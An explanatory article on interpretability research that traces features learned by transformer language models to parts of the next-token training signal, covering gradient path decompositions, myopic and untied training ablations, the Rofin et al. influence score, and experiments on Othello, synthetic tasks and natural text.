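# Attributing a Learned Feature to Specific Pathways of the Training Signal

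## How a loss becomes a feature, and what it means to ask for the cause

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network's outputs better fit a body of examples. As it trains, the network acquires internal features, which are patterns of activity that track some property of the input, such as the grammatical role of a word or the contents of a square on a game board. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and a measure of error, but they do not write the features themselves. The features form because corrections to the error flow back into the weights, by several routes at once. Attributing a feature to pathways of the training signal means finding out which of those routes produced it.

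### Next-token prediction and the transformer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Trott (2026), in *How a model got its weights*, uses the example "I like my coffee with cream and", where a good model gives "sugar" a high probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for "sugar" gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. Each position in a training text has its own loss, and training lowers the average.

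Most current language models are transformers. A transformer's computation forms a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. Each point on the grid has an activation, which is a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector in one column, followed from layer to layer, is called the residual stream, a notion that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, the stream after a layer equals the stream before it, plus the output of an attention module, plus the output of a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). At the top of each column, an output layer turns the final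 vector into probabilities for the next token.

The MLP works on each column separately, and attention is the only link between columns. At each position, attention forms a weighted sum of vectors computed from that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the vectors' content. An activation at position 5 can therefore affect the prediction of token 6 through its own column, but it can affect predictions of later tokens only through attention. The columns also share parameters. The MLP in layer 3 is the same at position 5 and position 50, so a correction from one position changes the computation at all of them.

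### Gradients as sums over paths

The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. This gradient is the training signal. The simplest optimiser step multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam, a commonly used optimiser, also keeps running averages over past steps.

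Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes the gradient. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) starts from a result Bauer published in 1974. If the computation is drawn as a graph, with an arrow wherever one quantity feeds into another, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is a sum over all directed paths from the weight to the loss. Each path contributes the product of the derivatives along its arrows.

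A three-node example with made-up numbers shows how a gradient adds up over paths. Let w be a weight, a = 2w an activation, and L = a² + w² the loss. At w = 1, the activation is 2. The path from w through a to L has derivatives 2 and 2a = 4, so it contributes their product, 8. The direct path from w to L has derivative 2w = 2, so it contributes 2. The gradient is the sum, 10. Differentiating L = 5w² directly gives 10w, which is also 10 at w = 1.

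In a real network, the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Backpropagation avoids listing them by working backwards from the loss and reusing intermediate results, so the amount of computation grows only with the number of arrows. It produces the total over all paths, but as Du and colleagues point out, the total doesn't show whether a few paths dominate it.

A stop-gradient recovers part of that information. It leaves a value unchanged in the forward computation but blocks gradients from passing back through it. With a stop-gradient on a, the loss is still 5, but backpropagation returns a gradient of only 2. Subtracting this from the full gradient of 10 leaves 8, the contribution of the path through a. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) applies the same subtraction to an activation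 in a transformer to split the training signal into three components.

The sum over paths also shows how the loss on a late token can shape what a transformer computes at an early one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as a sum over pairs of positions. Each term measures how the weights, as used at position i, affect the loss at position j, where j is either i or a later position. A text with three positions has six such terms, three of which link a computation to the loss at a later position. A text with 1,000 positions has 499,500 terms that link to a later position and 1,000 that do not, though these counts don't show how large the terms are. Training can therefore favour computations that reduce the loss at later positions, even though each loss scores only one prediction.

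All of this is local, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change from the current weights. In the example, if the gradient stayed at 10 as w moved from 1 to 0.5, the loss would fall by 5, to zero, but it actually falls to 1.25. Training consists of many steps, each with a new gradient, so an account of the whole run has to combine these local descriptions somehow.

### Finding a feature

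Here, a feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. The direction is a vector with the same number of entries as the activation, and the inner product of the two measures how strongly the feature is present. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation rather than a law, citing representations that curve through the activation space or spread over several interacting parts of it. They count a structure as a feature only if it predicts the concept and changing it changes the model's behaviour.

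A linear probe is the usual tool when the researcher already has a property in mind. OthelloGPT shows how it works. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes training this small transformer on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. The model was given only the list of squares played, without the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network.

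To probe for the board state, researchers run the model on many games, record the activations at some layer, and fit a linear map from those activations to the true state of each square. The map's accuracy on new games shows whether the activations encode the board linearly, and the fitted vectors serve as candidate feature directions. Li and colleagues labelled the squares "black", "white" and "empty". Their linear probes never got below a 20% error rate, while small nonlinear probes got down to 1.7%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 75% with the colour labels and about 35% on an untrained network. A probe may therefore fail only because the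 researcher tested for the wrong property.

A successful probe shows only a correlation, and the model might not use the information the probe finds. To test whether it did, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's directions to the residual stream, for instance to turn a square from "yours" into "mine", and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The model averaged 0.10 errors per test case, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

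A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the activations of the network being studied. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions, the columns of a matrix D. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises large coefficients, and λ sets the balance. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at one, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the second term by shrinking every coefficient and stretching the directions to compensate, without making z any sparser. Each direction becomes a candidate feature, which someone then has to interpret by looking at the inputs that activate it.

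These directions can depend on the tool used to find them as well as on the model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to evidence that autoencoders with different random starting weights can learn different features from the same network. Autoencoders are also not always necessary, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons provide an equally sparse set of features. An attribution method takes a direction as given, so if the direction is an artefact of the tool, even a precise attribution won't explain a feature of the model.

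### Features without an immediate use

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that the best possible predictor of random legal Othello games spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves. To do this, it only needs to know which moves are legal. On many boards, the colour of some squares doesn't affect which moves are legal, because no line of capture runs through those squares on this turn. Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for next-token prediction at a given point in a sequence if some optimal predictor of the next token does not compute it. The colour of such a square is useless in this sense, yet probes recover it better than chance.

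Probes recover the irrelevant squares less well than the squares that matter, though, and a different kind of test gives a similar result. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) retrained sequence models on small artificial datasets whose labels depended only on the underlying state, and looked at how the models extrapolated. Their Othello models tended to extrapolate from the set of legal next moves, not from the board itself. This is compatible with the 99.6%, because a probe measures what an outside reader can decode from the activations, while the retraining test measures what the model relies on when it learns something new. But it makes the partial recovery of the irrelevant squares harder to explain, since they should be missing if next-token prediction accounts for the representation, and as clear as the rest if the model simply learned the board.

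What a feature does in the finished network is a separate matter from what made training produce it, so studying that network more closely may not resolve this. Naomi Saphra made this point by analogy with evolution in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). A structure in a trained model may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that never had a function, or a stepping stone that some later structure needed. For example, Barez and colleagues describe induction heads, attention components that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it last time. Some of these heads later turn into components that carry out a task from a few examples in the prompt, and a study of the final checkpoint would show only their later function.

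How a feature is used can mislead us about why it formed, even if its function has never changed. Suppose that attention carries a feature from position 5 to position 9, where it helps. Two explanations can fit the same finished circuit. The feature may have formed because it reduced the loss at position 9. Or, under what Wu and colleagues call the breadcrumbs hypothesis, it formed because it helped at position 5 and only happens to be useful at position 9.

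Biderman and colleagues complain that most work on network internals examines what computations a model performs, not why they developed. Observing the training run is a start, but a feature can appear at the same time as a change in the gradient without being caused by it. The Gradient essay argues that causal claims require interventions.

### Three questions about cause

Even with interventions, "what caused this feature?" has more than one meaning. Biderman and colleagues describe the same problem in data attribution, the search for the training examples behind a behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model trained again, while others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how each example affected that particular model, and researchers often confuse the two.

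We can extend the three-node example to show why routes matter. We use the distance w moves as a proxy for the growth of a feature, take two optimiser steps with a learning rate of 0.05, and then repeat the run with a stop-gradient on a.

| | Full training signal | Path through a blocked |
|---|---|---|
| w at the start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Step 1: movement from the path through a | 0.40 | 0 |
| Step 1: movement from the path that skips a | 0.10 | 0.10 |
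| Step 2: movement from the path through a | 0.20 | 0 |
| Step 2: movement from the path that skips a | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| w at the end | 0.25 | 0.81 |

Asking which updates built the feature means adding up each update's contribution in the run that took place. The total movement was 0.75, of which updates from the path through *a* contributed 0.60.

To find out what would have happened without that part of the signal, we compare two runs. Without the path through a, w moves 0.19 instead of 0.75, so the path made a difference of 0.56. The bookkeeping figure is too high because the other path partly compensates when this one is removed. With w still at 0.90 after the first step, the other path's second update is 0.09 instead of 0.05.

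We can also ask by which route that part of the signal acted. The difference of 0.56 is the sum of 0.60 from the path's own updates and −0.04 from its effect on the other path's later updates. Epidemiologists call this kind of quantity a path-specific effect and have a body of theory about when it can be known. With two steps and one weight, the table shows every term. In a transformer, each update changes millions of weights and, through them, every later gradient, so a component of the training signal can produce a feature through its own updates, or it can produce something else that lets another component produce the feature.

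## Splitting and scoring the next-token training signal

To trace a feature to one route of the training signal, a researcher has to separate the gradient by route and measure how each part affects the feature. At ICLR 2026, Rofin and colleagues presented a method that does both. It builds on work by Wu and colleagues, who asked how much of a transformer's computation at one position exists to help predictions at later positions.

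### Off-diagonal terms and myopic training

The terms in Wu and colleagues' sum over pairs of positions form a grid, where each row is a position at which the weights act and each column is a position of the loss. The diagonal terms are each position's effect on its own prediction. Wu and colleagues call the effects on later predictions the off-diagonal terms and regard them as the training signal for pre-caching, in which a model computes something at an early position because it will be needed at a later one.

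Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, divide the gradient the same way, calling the diagonal part the "prediction" gradient and the rest the "state" gradient. They argue that the two compete for the same activations, and they designed a transformer that sends the two gradients to different positions by inserting an extra token after every input token.

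Myopic training removes the off-diagonal terms with stop-gradients, which keep the gradient of the loss at one position from reaching the activations at another. The model can still use activations from earlier positions, but training no longer adjusts them to be more useful at later ones.

Wu and colleagues also define a fully myopic model. Suppose the model's weights are held fixed at all earlier positions, and only the weights used at the current position can change. The model is myopic if its existing weights are still the best choice there, meaning that they give the lowest loss on the immediate prediction, summed over positions. The earlier weights are held fixed because minimising each position's loss with one common set of weights would also adjust the earlier positions to help the current one. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent without the off-diagonal terms converges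 to a myopic model, but only under conditions that neural networks don't meet. In particular, the loss must be strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl). The theorem gives a reason to use the procedure, but it doesn't guarantee that a real training run will produce a myopic model.

Studies differ in where they place the stop-gradients. Attention reads an earlier position through a key, which helps determine how much weight that position gets, and a value, which is the content it passes on. Two weight matrices compute the key and the value from the residual stream. Wu and colleagues put the stop-gradient before these matrices, so a later loss still trains them. Rofin and colleagues put it after the matrices, which blocks that training too. Two experiments with "myopic" models may therefore have removed different amounts of the training signal.

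The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. If the gap is small, good predictions don't require pre-caching. But as Wu and colleagues point out, an ordinary model could still use a lot of computation for pre-caching if this worsens its immediate predictions almost as much as it improves later ones. The gap also doesn't identify the features involved. Identifying them requires splitting the training signal at the activation where each feature appears.

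### Splitting the gradient at one activation

Choose a layer k and a position i. The residual-stream vector there is the chosen activation. Let Gⱼ be the gradient of the loss at position j with respect to the weights, where the loss at position j scores the prediction of token j + 1. Let Sⱼ be the same gradient, but with a stop-gradient on the chosen activation. As in the three-node example, the difference Gⱼ − Sⱼ is the part of the gradient that passes through the activation. Rofin and colleagues define the components as follows:

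- direct = Gᵢ − Sᵢ
- pre-cached = the sum of Gⱼ − Sⱼ over every position j except i
- shared = the sum of Sⱼ over every position j

Positions before i add nothing to the pre-cached component, because the chosen activation can't affect their predictions. It takes two lines to show that the components add up to the full gradient:

direct + pre-cached = ΣGⱼ − ΣSⱼ

direct + pre-cached + shared = ΣGⱼ − ΣSⱼ + ΣSⱼ = ΣGⱼ

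The same subtraction would split any differentiable loss at any point in its computation, whether or not the model is a transformer, so the components adding up isn't evidence that they correspond to separate learning mechanisms.

An invented example with one weight shows how the split works and how much it depends on the chosen activation. From here on, θ stands for a model's weights, here a single number. The model multiplies each of its two inputs, 1 and 2, by θ, giving activations a = θ at position 1 and b = 2θ at position 2. Attention then adds a to b, giving c = 3θ. The model predicts a at position 1, where the correct answer is 2, and c at position 2, where the correct answer is 6. Each loss is half the squared error. Both predictions are right when θ = 2, but training starts at θ = 1, where a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3.

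Three paths lead from θ to the losses. The path through a to the first loss contributes −1 to the gradient. The path through a and then attention to the second loss contributes −3, and the path through b to the second loss contributes −6. The full gradient is −10, but how it splits into components depends on where the stop-gradient goes.

| Chosen activation | Direct | Pre-cached | Shared | Total |
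|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (position 1) | −1 | −3 | −6 | −10 |
| b (position 2, before attention) | −6 | 0 | −4 | −10 |
| c (position 2, after attention) | −9 | 0 | −1 | −10 |

The path from position 1 to the second loss contributes −3 in every row. It counts as pre-cached if the chosen activation is a, as shared if it is b, and as direct if it is c. The pre-cached share of a training run is therefore defined only for a given activation. The split used by Monea and colleagues doesn't depend on that choice, because it sorts the gradient by the position at which the weights act. In the example, it always gives −7 for prediction and −3 for state. However, it can't be focused on the layer where a feature appears.

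The shared component is what remains after the subtraction. Rofin and colleagues associate it with circuit sharing. Training may produce a feature because it is useful at position j, and since positions i and j use the same weights, the feature also appears at position i, where it is useless. But the shared component also includes some of the gradient from later losses, although that gradient's purpose resembles pre-caching. This gradient bypasses the chosen activation because attention in layer k and below reads position i before the activation exists. The shared component also includes all the gradient for the layers above k, whose weights can't affect the chosen activation. A large shared component is therefore weak evidence of transfer between positions.

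### Ablation by retraining

One way to test a component's importance is to retrain without it. Rofin and colleagues use myopic training to ablate pre-caching, but this doesn't remove exactly the pre-cached component. That component is defined for one activation, whereas myopic training acts on all positions and layers at once. Myopic training also blocks some of the gradient that the split counts as direct. In the example, it removes the −3, which is part of the direct component if the chosen activation is c.

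Untied training ablates circuit sharing by giving the model one set of weights for the positions before a chosen position m and another for the rest of the sequence. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones, and gradients from later losses still flow back through attention into the first set of weights, so pre-caching remains possible. But a circuit that forms in the second set no longer appears at the early positions automatically.

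Combining the two ablations prevents any token after the boundary from affecting how the first set of weights trains. Rofin and colleagues compare this model to a split-brain patient, whose two hemispheres do not communicate. If such a model still represents a feature before the boundary, the feature must have come from the losses there.

Untying the weights only prevents sharing across the boundary, since positions on the same side still use the same weights. It therefore works best for tasks where a feature becomes useful at a known point. Untying also doubles the number of weights and leaves each set with fewer positions to learn from, so circuit sharing may not explain all of the difference between tied and untied models.

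Rofin and colleagues expect the two ablations to impair the model in different ways. An induction head, for example, needs one attention layer to prepare information that another layer uses. If that information doesn't help the immediate prediction at any position, myopic training provides no signal to develop it, and the circuit can form only by accident. Untied training still provides that signal, so the model should be able to learn the task, although it may have to learn the same feature twice.

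Both procedures produce a new model with its own training history. Rofin and colleagues instead use a score to find out how the components contributed in the original run.

### The influence score

The score starts from a measure of how far a feature still has to go. Let w be the feature's direction, obtained from a linear probe on the finished model. For a given input, take the inner product of w with the current model's activation, r(θ), and with the finished model's activation, r(θ*). The feature mismatch is half the squared difference between them:

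R = ½(⟨w, r(θ)⟩ − ⟨w, r(θ*)⟩)²

At the end of training R is zero by construction, since the current model is then the finished one. The influence of a component G is the rate at which R changes as the weights move along G. By the chain rule, this is the inner product of G with ∇R, the gradient of the mismatch with respect to the weights. Plain gradient descent moves the weights against the loss gradient, so a positive influence means that the component's update brings the feature closer to its final form. If θ₀ is the starting point and η is the learning rate, then

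R(θ₀) ≈ η × (the sum of the influences over all steps and all components)

The sum for one component is its integrated influence, which Rofin and colleagues interpret as its overall contribution to the feature. The sum describes only the training run that took place, so it may not be a causal effect.

In the example, let the feature be the activation a, which reaches 2 in the finished model. The mismatch is then R = ½(θ − 2)². At θ = 1, this is 0.5, and ∇R is −1. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step looks like this:

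| Component | Gradient | Influence | Change in θ | Predicted fall in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −1 | 1 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pre-cached | −3 | 3 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| Shared | −6 | 6 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | −10 | 10 | +0.50 | 0.50 |

This step moves θ only to 1.5 and reduces R by 0.375, to 0.125, whereas the score predicted that it would eliminate the mismatch. If training continues, the distance from θ to 2 halves at each step, and the predicted falls add up to 0.67, although R can only fall by 0.5 in total. A learning rate ten times smaller reduces the sum to 0.51. The components' shares stay at 10%, 30% and 60% throughout, but only because their gradients stay in the same proportion in this simple example.

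Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) met the same problem in *LCA*, which adds up first-order terms over a training run to divide the change in the loss among individual weights. They found that the first-order term was often inaccurate because the loss surface is curved. To correct this, they averaged the gradients at the start, midpoint and end of each step, weighted 1:4:1, and subdivided the step further if the error was still too large. In the example, the same average gives a ∇R of −0.75 for the first step. Multiplied by the movement of 0.5, this gives the correct fall of 0.375. The correction requires extra gradient calculations at every step, which the influence score as Rofin and colleagues define it does not use.

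It is hard to predict how much this matters. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) measured only a small difference between the first- and second-order values, even though it splits changes in the loss along directions of especially high curvature, where the second-order term could be expected to dominate. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, report a much worse case. They fine-tuned small language models on a new task and tracked how much probability the models still gave to the set of answers from an old one. In one run of 128 updates, the first-order terms predicted that the corresponding part of the loss would fall by 0.464 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural), but it rose by 0.136 nats.

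These studies measured changes in loss rather than in a feature mismatch, but their sums have the same form as the influence score. The simplest safeguard would be to compare the total score with the actual fall in R. If the difference is larger than the gap between two components' scores, the ranking of those components isn't reliable.

Even when computed exactly, the score depends on how the finished model represents the feature. If the model encodes a property along one direction early in training and along another at the end, the early updates may get little credit, or even a negative score, although a probe trained at that stage would have found the property easily. The formula also tracks R on a fixed input, while the method computes each influence on a new training batch, so the sum is only meaningful if the batches are similar enough for their differences to average out.

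### The correction for Adam

Rofin and colleagues train their models with Adam, whose running averages complicate the split. For each weight, Adam keeps an average of past gradients, called the first moment or momentum, and an average of their squares, called the second moment. The update is the first moment divided by the square root of the second, times the learning rate, with small corrections.

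The first moment is an average of gradients, so each component can have its own momentum, and the three add up to the ordinary one. The second moment can't be split this way because the square of a sum contains products of different components. Rofin and colleagues therefore compute it from the full gradient and use it to scale all three momenta. The resulting three steps add up exactly to the step that Adam took, and each replaces G in the influence formula. These steps already include the minus sign of gradient descent, so a helpful component now has a negative inner product with ∇R. The sign must be reversed for a positive score to still mean progress towards the feature.

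The common scale makes the components add up, but it also makes the size of each component's step depend on the others. At Adam's first update, after bias correction, the first moment equals the gradient and the square root of the second moment equals the gradient's absolute value. In the example, the gradient of −10 therefore produces a step of size η, of which the pre-cached part is 0.3η. Without the shared component, the gradient would be −4 and the step would still have size η, but the pre-cached part would be 0.75η, even though its own gradient is −3 in both cases. Adam can therefore increase the effect of one component when another is missing, and a score from the original run does not reflect this.

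Momentum also combines gradients from different training steps. With a typical setting, the current gradient makes up only a tenth of the first moment, and the rest comes from gradients at earlier weights. Ruscio and colleagues separated these two parts in 13 fine-tuning runs, again using a shared second moment. In every run, the stored gradients tended to reduce the probability of the old task's answers, while the current gradients tended to restore it. A component's score at a given step may therefore reflect its earlier gradients more than what it contributes at that step.

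### Why the method needs two runs

The mismatch refers to the final weights and to a direction found by probing the final model, and neither exists while the first run is under way. Rofin and colleagues therefore train the model twice:

1. Train the model normally and keep the final weights.
2. Record the finished model's activations and fit linear probes to them. Each probe supplies a direction w for a particular layer and position.
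3. Start again from the same initial weights, with the same data order and random seed.
4. At each batch, backpropagate the losses with and without the stop-gradient, and subtract to get the components. Update the three momenta.
5. Run the finished model on the same batch, compute the mismatch for each probe, and backpropagate once more to get ∇R.
6. Take the inner product of ∇R with each component's step, and add the results to the running totals.

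Saving all the components during the first run instead would take too much disk space. One model in the experiments has six layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, which implies about 4.7 million weights outside the embeddings. Storing three components for each of 5,000 steps, at four bytes per number, would take about 280 gigabytes for a single layer and position.

The second run has to follow the first closely, or the scores will measure progress towards a model that the second run won't reach. This is easy to check, because the mismatch should be zero at the end. Cost is a greater obstacle. Few researchers can afford to train a large language model once, let alone repeat the run with several extra backpropagations per batch.

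### A shortcut for finished models

For a model they can't retrain, Rofin and colleagues propose Q(w), a quantity that requires only the final weights. They alter the feature at position i and see which predictions change. The feature counts as more direct if the change mainly affects the next token's prediction, and as more pre-cached if it mainly affects predictions of later tokens.

The connection with the influence score comes from the fact that both the direct and the pre-cached component pass through the chosen activation. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of that activation with respect to the weights. Let d be the gradient of the immediate loss with respect to the activation, and p the gradient of the summed later losses. By the chain rule, the direct component is Jᵀd and the pre-cached component is Jᵀp. The gradient of the mismatch is Δ·Jᵀw, where Δ is the gap between the current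 and final values of the feature. Taking inner products gives

direct influence = Δ·wᵀJJᵀd

pre-cached influence = Δ·wᵀJJᵀp

Rofin and colleagues then treat JJᵀ as if it were a single number, so it cancels and the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence is wᵀp / wᵀd. To first order, adding Δ·w to the activation changes the later losses by Δ·wᵀp and the immediate loss by Δ·wᵀd. The ratio of influences is therefore about the same as the ratio of these two changes in loss.

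The last step replaces losses with predictions. If the finished model gives exactly the true probabilities, the expected increase in loss at a position equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the altered prediction. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The result is

Q(w) = (the sum of the KL divergences for later tokens) / (the KL divergence for the immediate next token)

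Rofin and colleagues computed it for Gemma 2, a Google language model, using feature directions from a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, they collected texts in which it was strongly active and found the token where it peaked. They set the feature's coefficient to zero at that token, put the rebuilt activation back into the model, and compared the predictions with and without the change. The texts ended ten tokens after the peak, so Q excludes any later effect. They averaged the results over several texts and dropped features whose removal had almost no effect.

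The derivation relies on several approximations. Removing a strongly active feature is a large change, so the first-order expansion may be poor. Real models also don't fit their data perfectly, so an alteration may improve a prediction. Because the KL divergence is never negative, it counts even an improvement as harm.

Rofin and colleagues don't list a further assumption, that the matrix JJᵀ can be treated as a number. This is harmless if JJᵀ only stretches or shrinks w. In general, though, a weight update that moves the activation in one direction also moves it in others. Suppose that the activation has two entries, that JJᵀ has 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and that w points along the first entry. If d = (1, 0) and p = (0, 1), the simplified ratio is 0, so the pre-cached influence appears to be zero, but the actual ratio is 1 to 2.

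Rofin and colleagues stress that Q describes only the region around the finished model. If a feature's function changed during training, as with the induction heads that later take on another task, Q would reflect only its function at the end.

The one-weight example suggests that being close to the final weights isn't enough either. In the finished model, θ is 2, and changing a slightly shifts both predictions equally. For a squared error, half the squared shift replaces the KL divergence, so Q is 1. Yet the pre-cached influence was three times the direct influence at every step of training, however close θ was to 2. Q differs from this ratio because a and b depend on the same weight. During training both were too low, which made the error at position 2 three times the error at position 1. Changing a in the finished model leaves b at its correct value, whereas in training b was never correct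 while a was wrong.

Q also has no term for the shared component, because altering an activation gives no information about the gradient that bypassed it. A feature could arise almost entirely from circuit sharing and still have a high, medium or low Q.

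## What the experiments on gradient routes found

Wu et al. and Rofin et al. both began with artificial tasks, for which they could work out in advance what a transformer should compute at an early position for use at a later one. They could not do this for natural text, so the results there are harder to interpret.

### Tasks that reward preparation

Wu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 64 random numbers, each paired with the toss of a biased coin. On tails, the correct answer at that position is the number itself. On heads, it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers x. An efficient model computes sin(10x) in its first layer at every position, although this doesn't affect the answer there. Its second layer can then add the ten finished values. Without this preparation, the second layer must compute all ten sines from the raw numbers at once, which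 is much harder for a network of the same size.

The table shows the models' Huber loss divided by the probability of heads. Huber loss resembles squared error but grows more slowly for large errors. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

| Probability of heads | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

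When heads has a probability of 0.01, about 90% of the sines are never needed because none of the next ten tosses is heads, but the ordinary model computes them anyway. Linear probes recovered sin(10x) after the first layer, and the probes couldn't have computed it from x themselves because x and sin(10x) are almost uncorrelated. Gradients from later losses can therefore produce a feature with no immediate use, at least in a task built to reward it.

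In a less contrived example, Wu and colleagues trained transformers the size of GPT-2 to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When one number had seven digits and the other four, the ordinary model was right 96% of the time and the myopic model 60%. In another experiment, they padded numbers of at most five digits with zeros to a length of ten. On pairs of five-digit numbers, the ordinary model reached 99%, while the myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% without padding to 5% with it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model uses the extra positions for computation, which myopic training does not encourage. They think the myopic model got worse because the relevant digits are harder to pick out with attention in a longer input.

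Rofin and colleagues designed two tasks to compare pre-caching with circuit sharing. In Majority, a sequence begins with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the other ten are drawn from the most frequent token in the first half, or from several if they tie. In Conditioned Majority, the second half is drawn from the tokens that most often followed the token A. The features of interest are "the most frequent token so far" and "the preceding token is A". Neither helps predict the random first half. Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer models with ten random seeds and measured their accuracy on the first token of the second half.

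| Task | Ordinary, shared weights | Ordinary, untied weights | Myopic, shared weights | Myopic, untied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.76 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.09 |

Conditioned Majority needs one attention layer to mark the tokens that follow an A and another to count them. Myopic training does not train the model to do this marking, and accuracy drops to 0.76 whether or not the weights are shared. Majority needs only one attention layer, and the ablations hardly affect accuracy on it.

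The ablations do affect the features. In both tasks, probes showed that the representation during the first half was weakest in models with both ablations, and restoring either pre-caching or sharing strengthened it. A model's accuracy is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether an ablation has changed its features.

The influence scores gave mixed results. In Majority, as Rofin and colleagues expected, the feature came mainly from the shared component throughout the first half and mainly from the other components at the tenth token, where the model first needs it to predict the next token. In Conditioned Majority, the pre-cached component dominated when the weights were untied, but there was no clear pattern when they were shared. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the shared-weight model learned a less robust shortcut instead of the two-layer circuit, which would also explain why it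 did slightly worse than the untied model. That may be right, but they chose this task because they thought they knew the circuit, so the unclear result is a reason for caution where nobody knows the circuit.

### How much text prediction depends on later losses

For natural text, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 nats per token and the myopic model 3.40, a myopia gap of 0.12. A third model, which had no access to earlier positions, reached 5.33. Access to earlier positions therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 nats in the ordinary model and by 1.93, or 94% as much, in the myopic model, which had no training signal to prepare information for later positions.

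This small gap could hide pre-caching that hurts immediate predictions almost as much as it helps later ones. To check, Wu and colleagues trained another model that read its past activations from the finished ordinary model and only had to make the immediate prediction. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens seems to raise the ordinary model's loss on immediate predictions by only about 0.02 nats. They conclude that models of this size mostly leave "breadcrumbs", meaning that they compute what helps the current prediction, and it turns out to help later ones too.

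Rofin and colleagues trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. They got losses of 2.53 ± 0.10 with ordinary training and 3.29 ± 0.02 with myopic training. The gap of 0.76 is more than six times the one Wu and colleagues measured, but the two experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
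| Myopia gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Size of the residual stream | 768 | 128 |
| Data | Reading-comprehension texts | Children's stories |
| Sequence length | 64 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Training steps | About 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens processed | About 294 million | About 66 million |
| Do later losses train the key and value matrices? | Yes | No |

Model size is unlikely to be the reason, because Wu and colleagues found that the gap grows with size, and Rofin and colleagues used a far smaller model. The data may matter more. Children's stories repeat names and objects, which rewards copying from earlier in the text, and copying can depend on information prepared at one position for use at another. Training length could also contribute if myopic models learn more slowly and would partly catch up with more training. Rofin and colleagues' myopic models were well behind from very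 early in training, but 1,000 steps is too few to show where they would have ended up.

The placement of the stop-gradient may be the most important difference. As Rofin and colleagues describe their procedure, the key and value matrices learn only from positions that attend to themselves. Nothing trains these matrices to pass on useful information from an early activation in a form that later positions can use. This hinders breadcrumbs as well as pre-caching, so the 0.76 gap probably overstates the importance of pre-caching. Training the same model on the same dataset with each placement would show by how much.

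Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching. Their evidence is the difference in loss, which doesn't directly measure whether the myopic models' stories were coherent.

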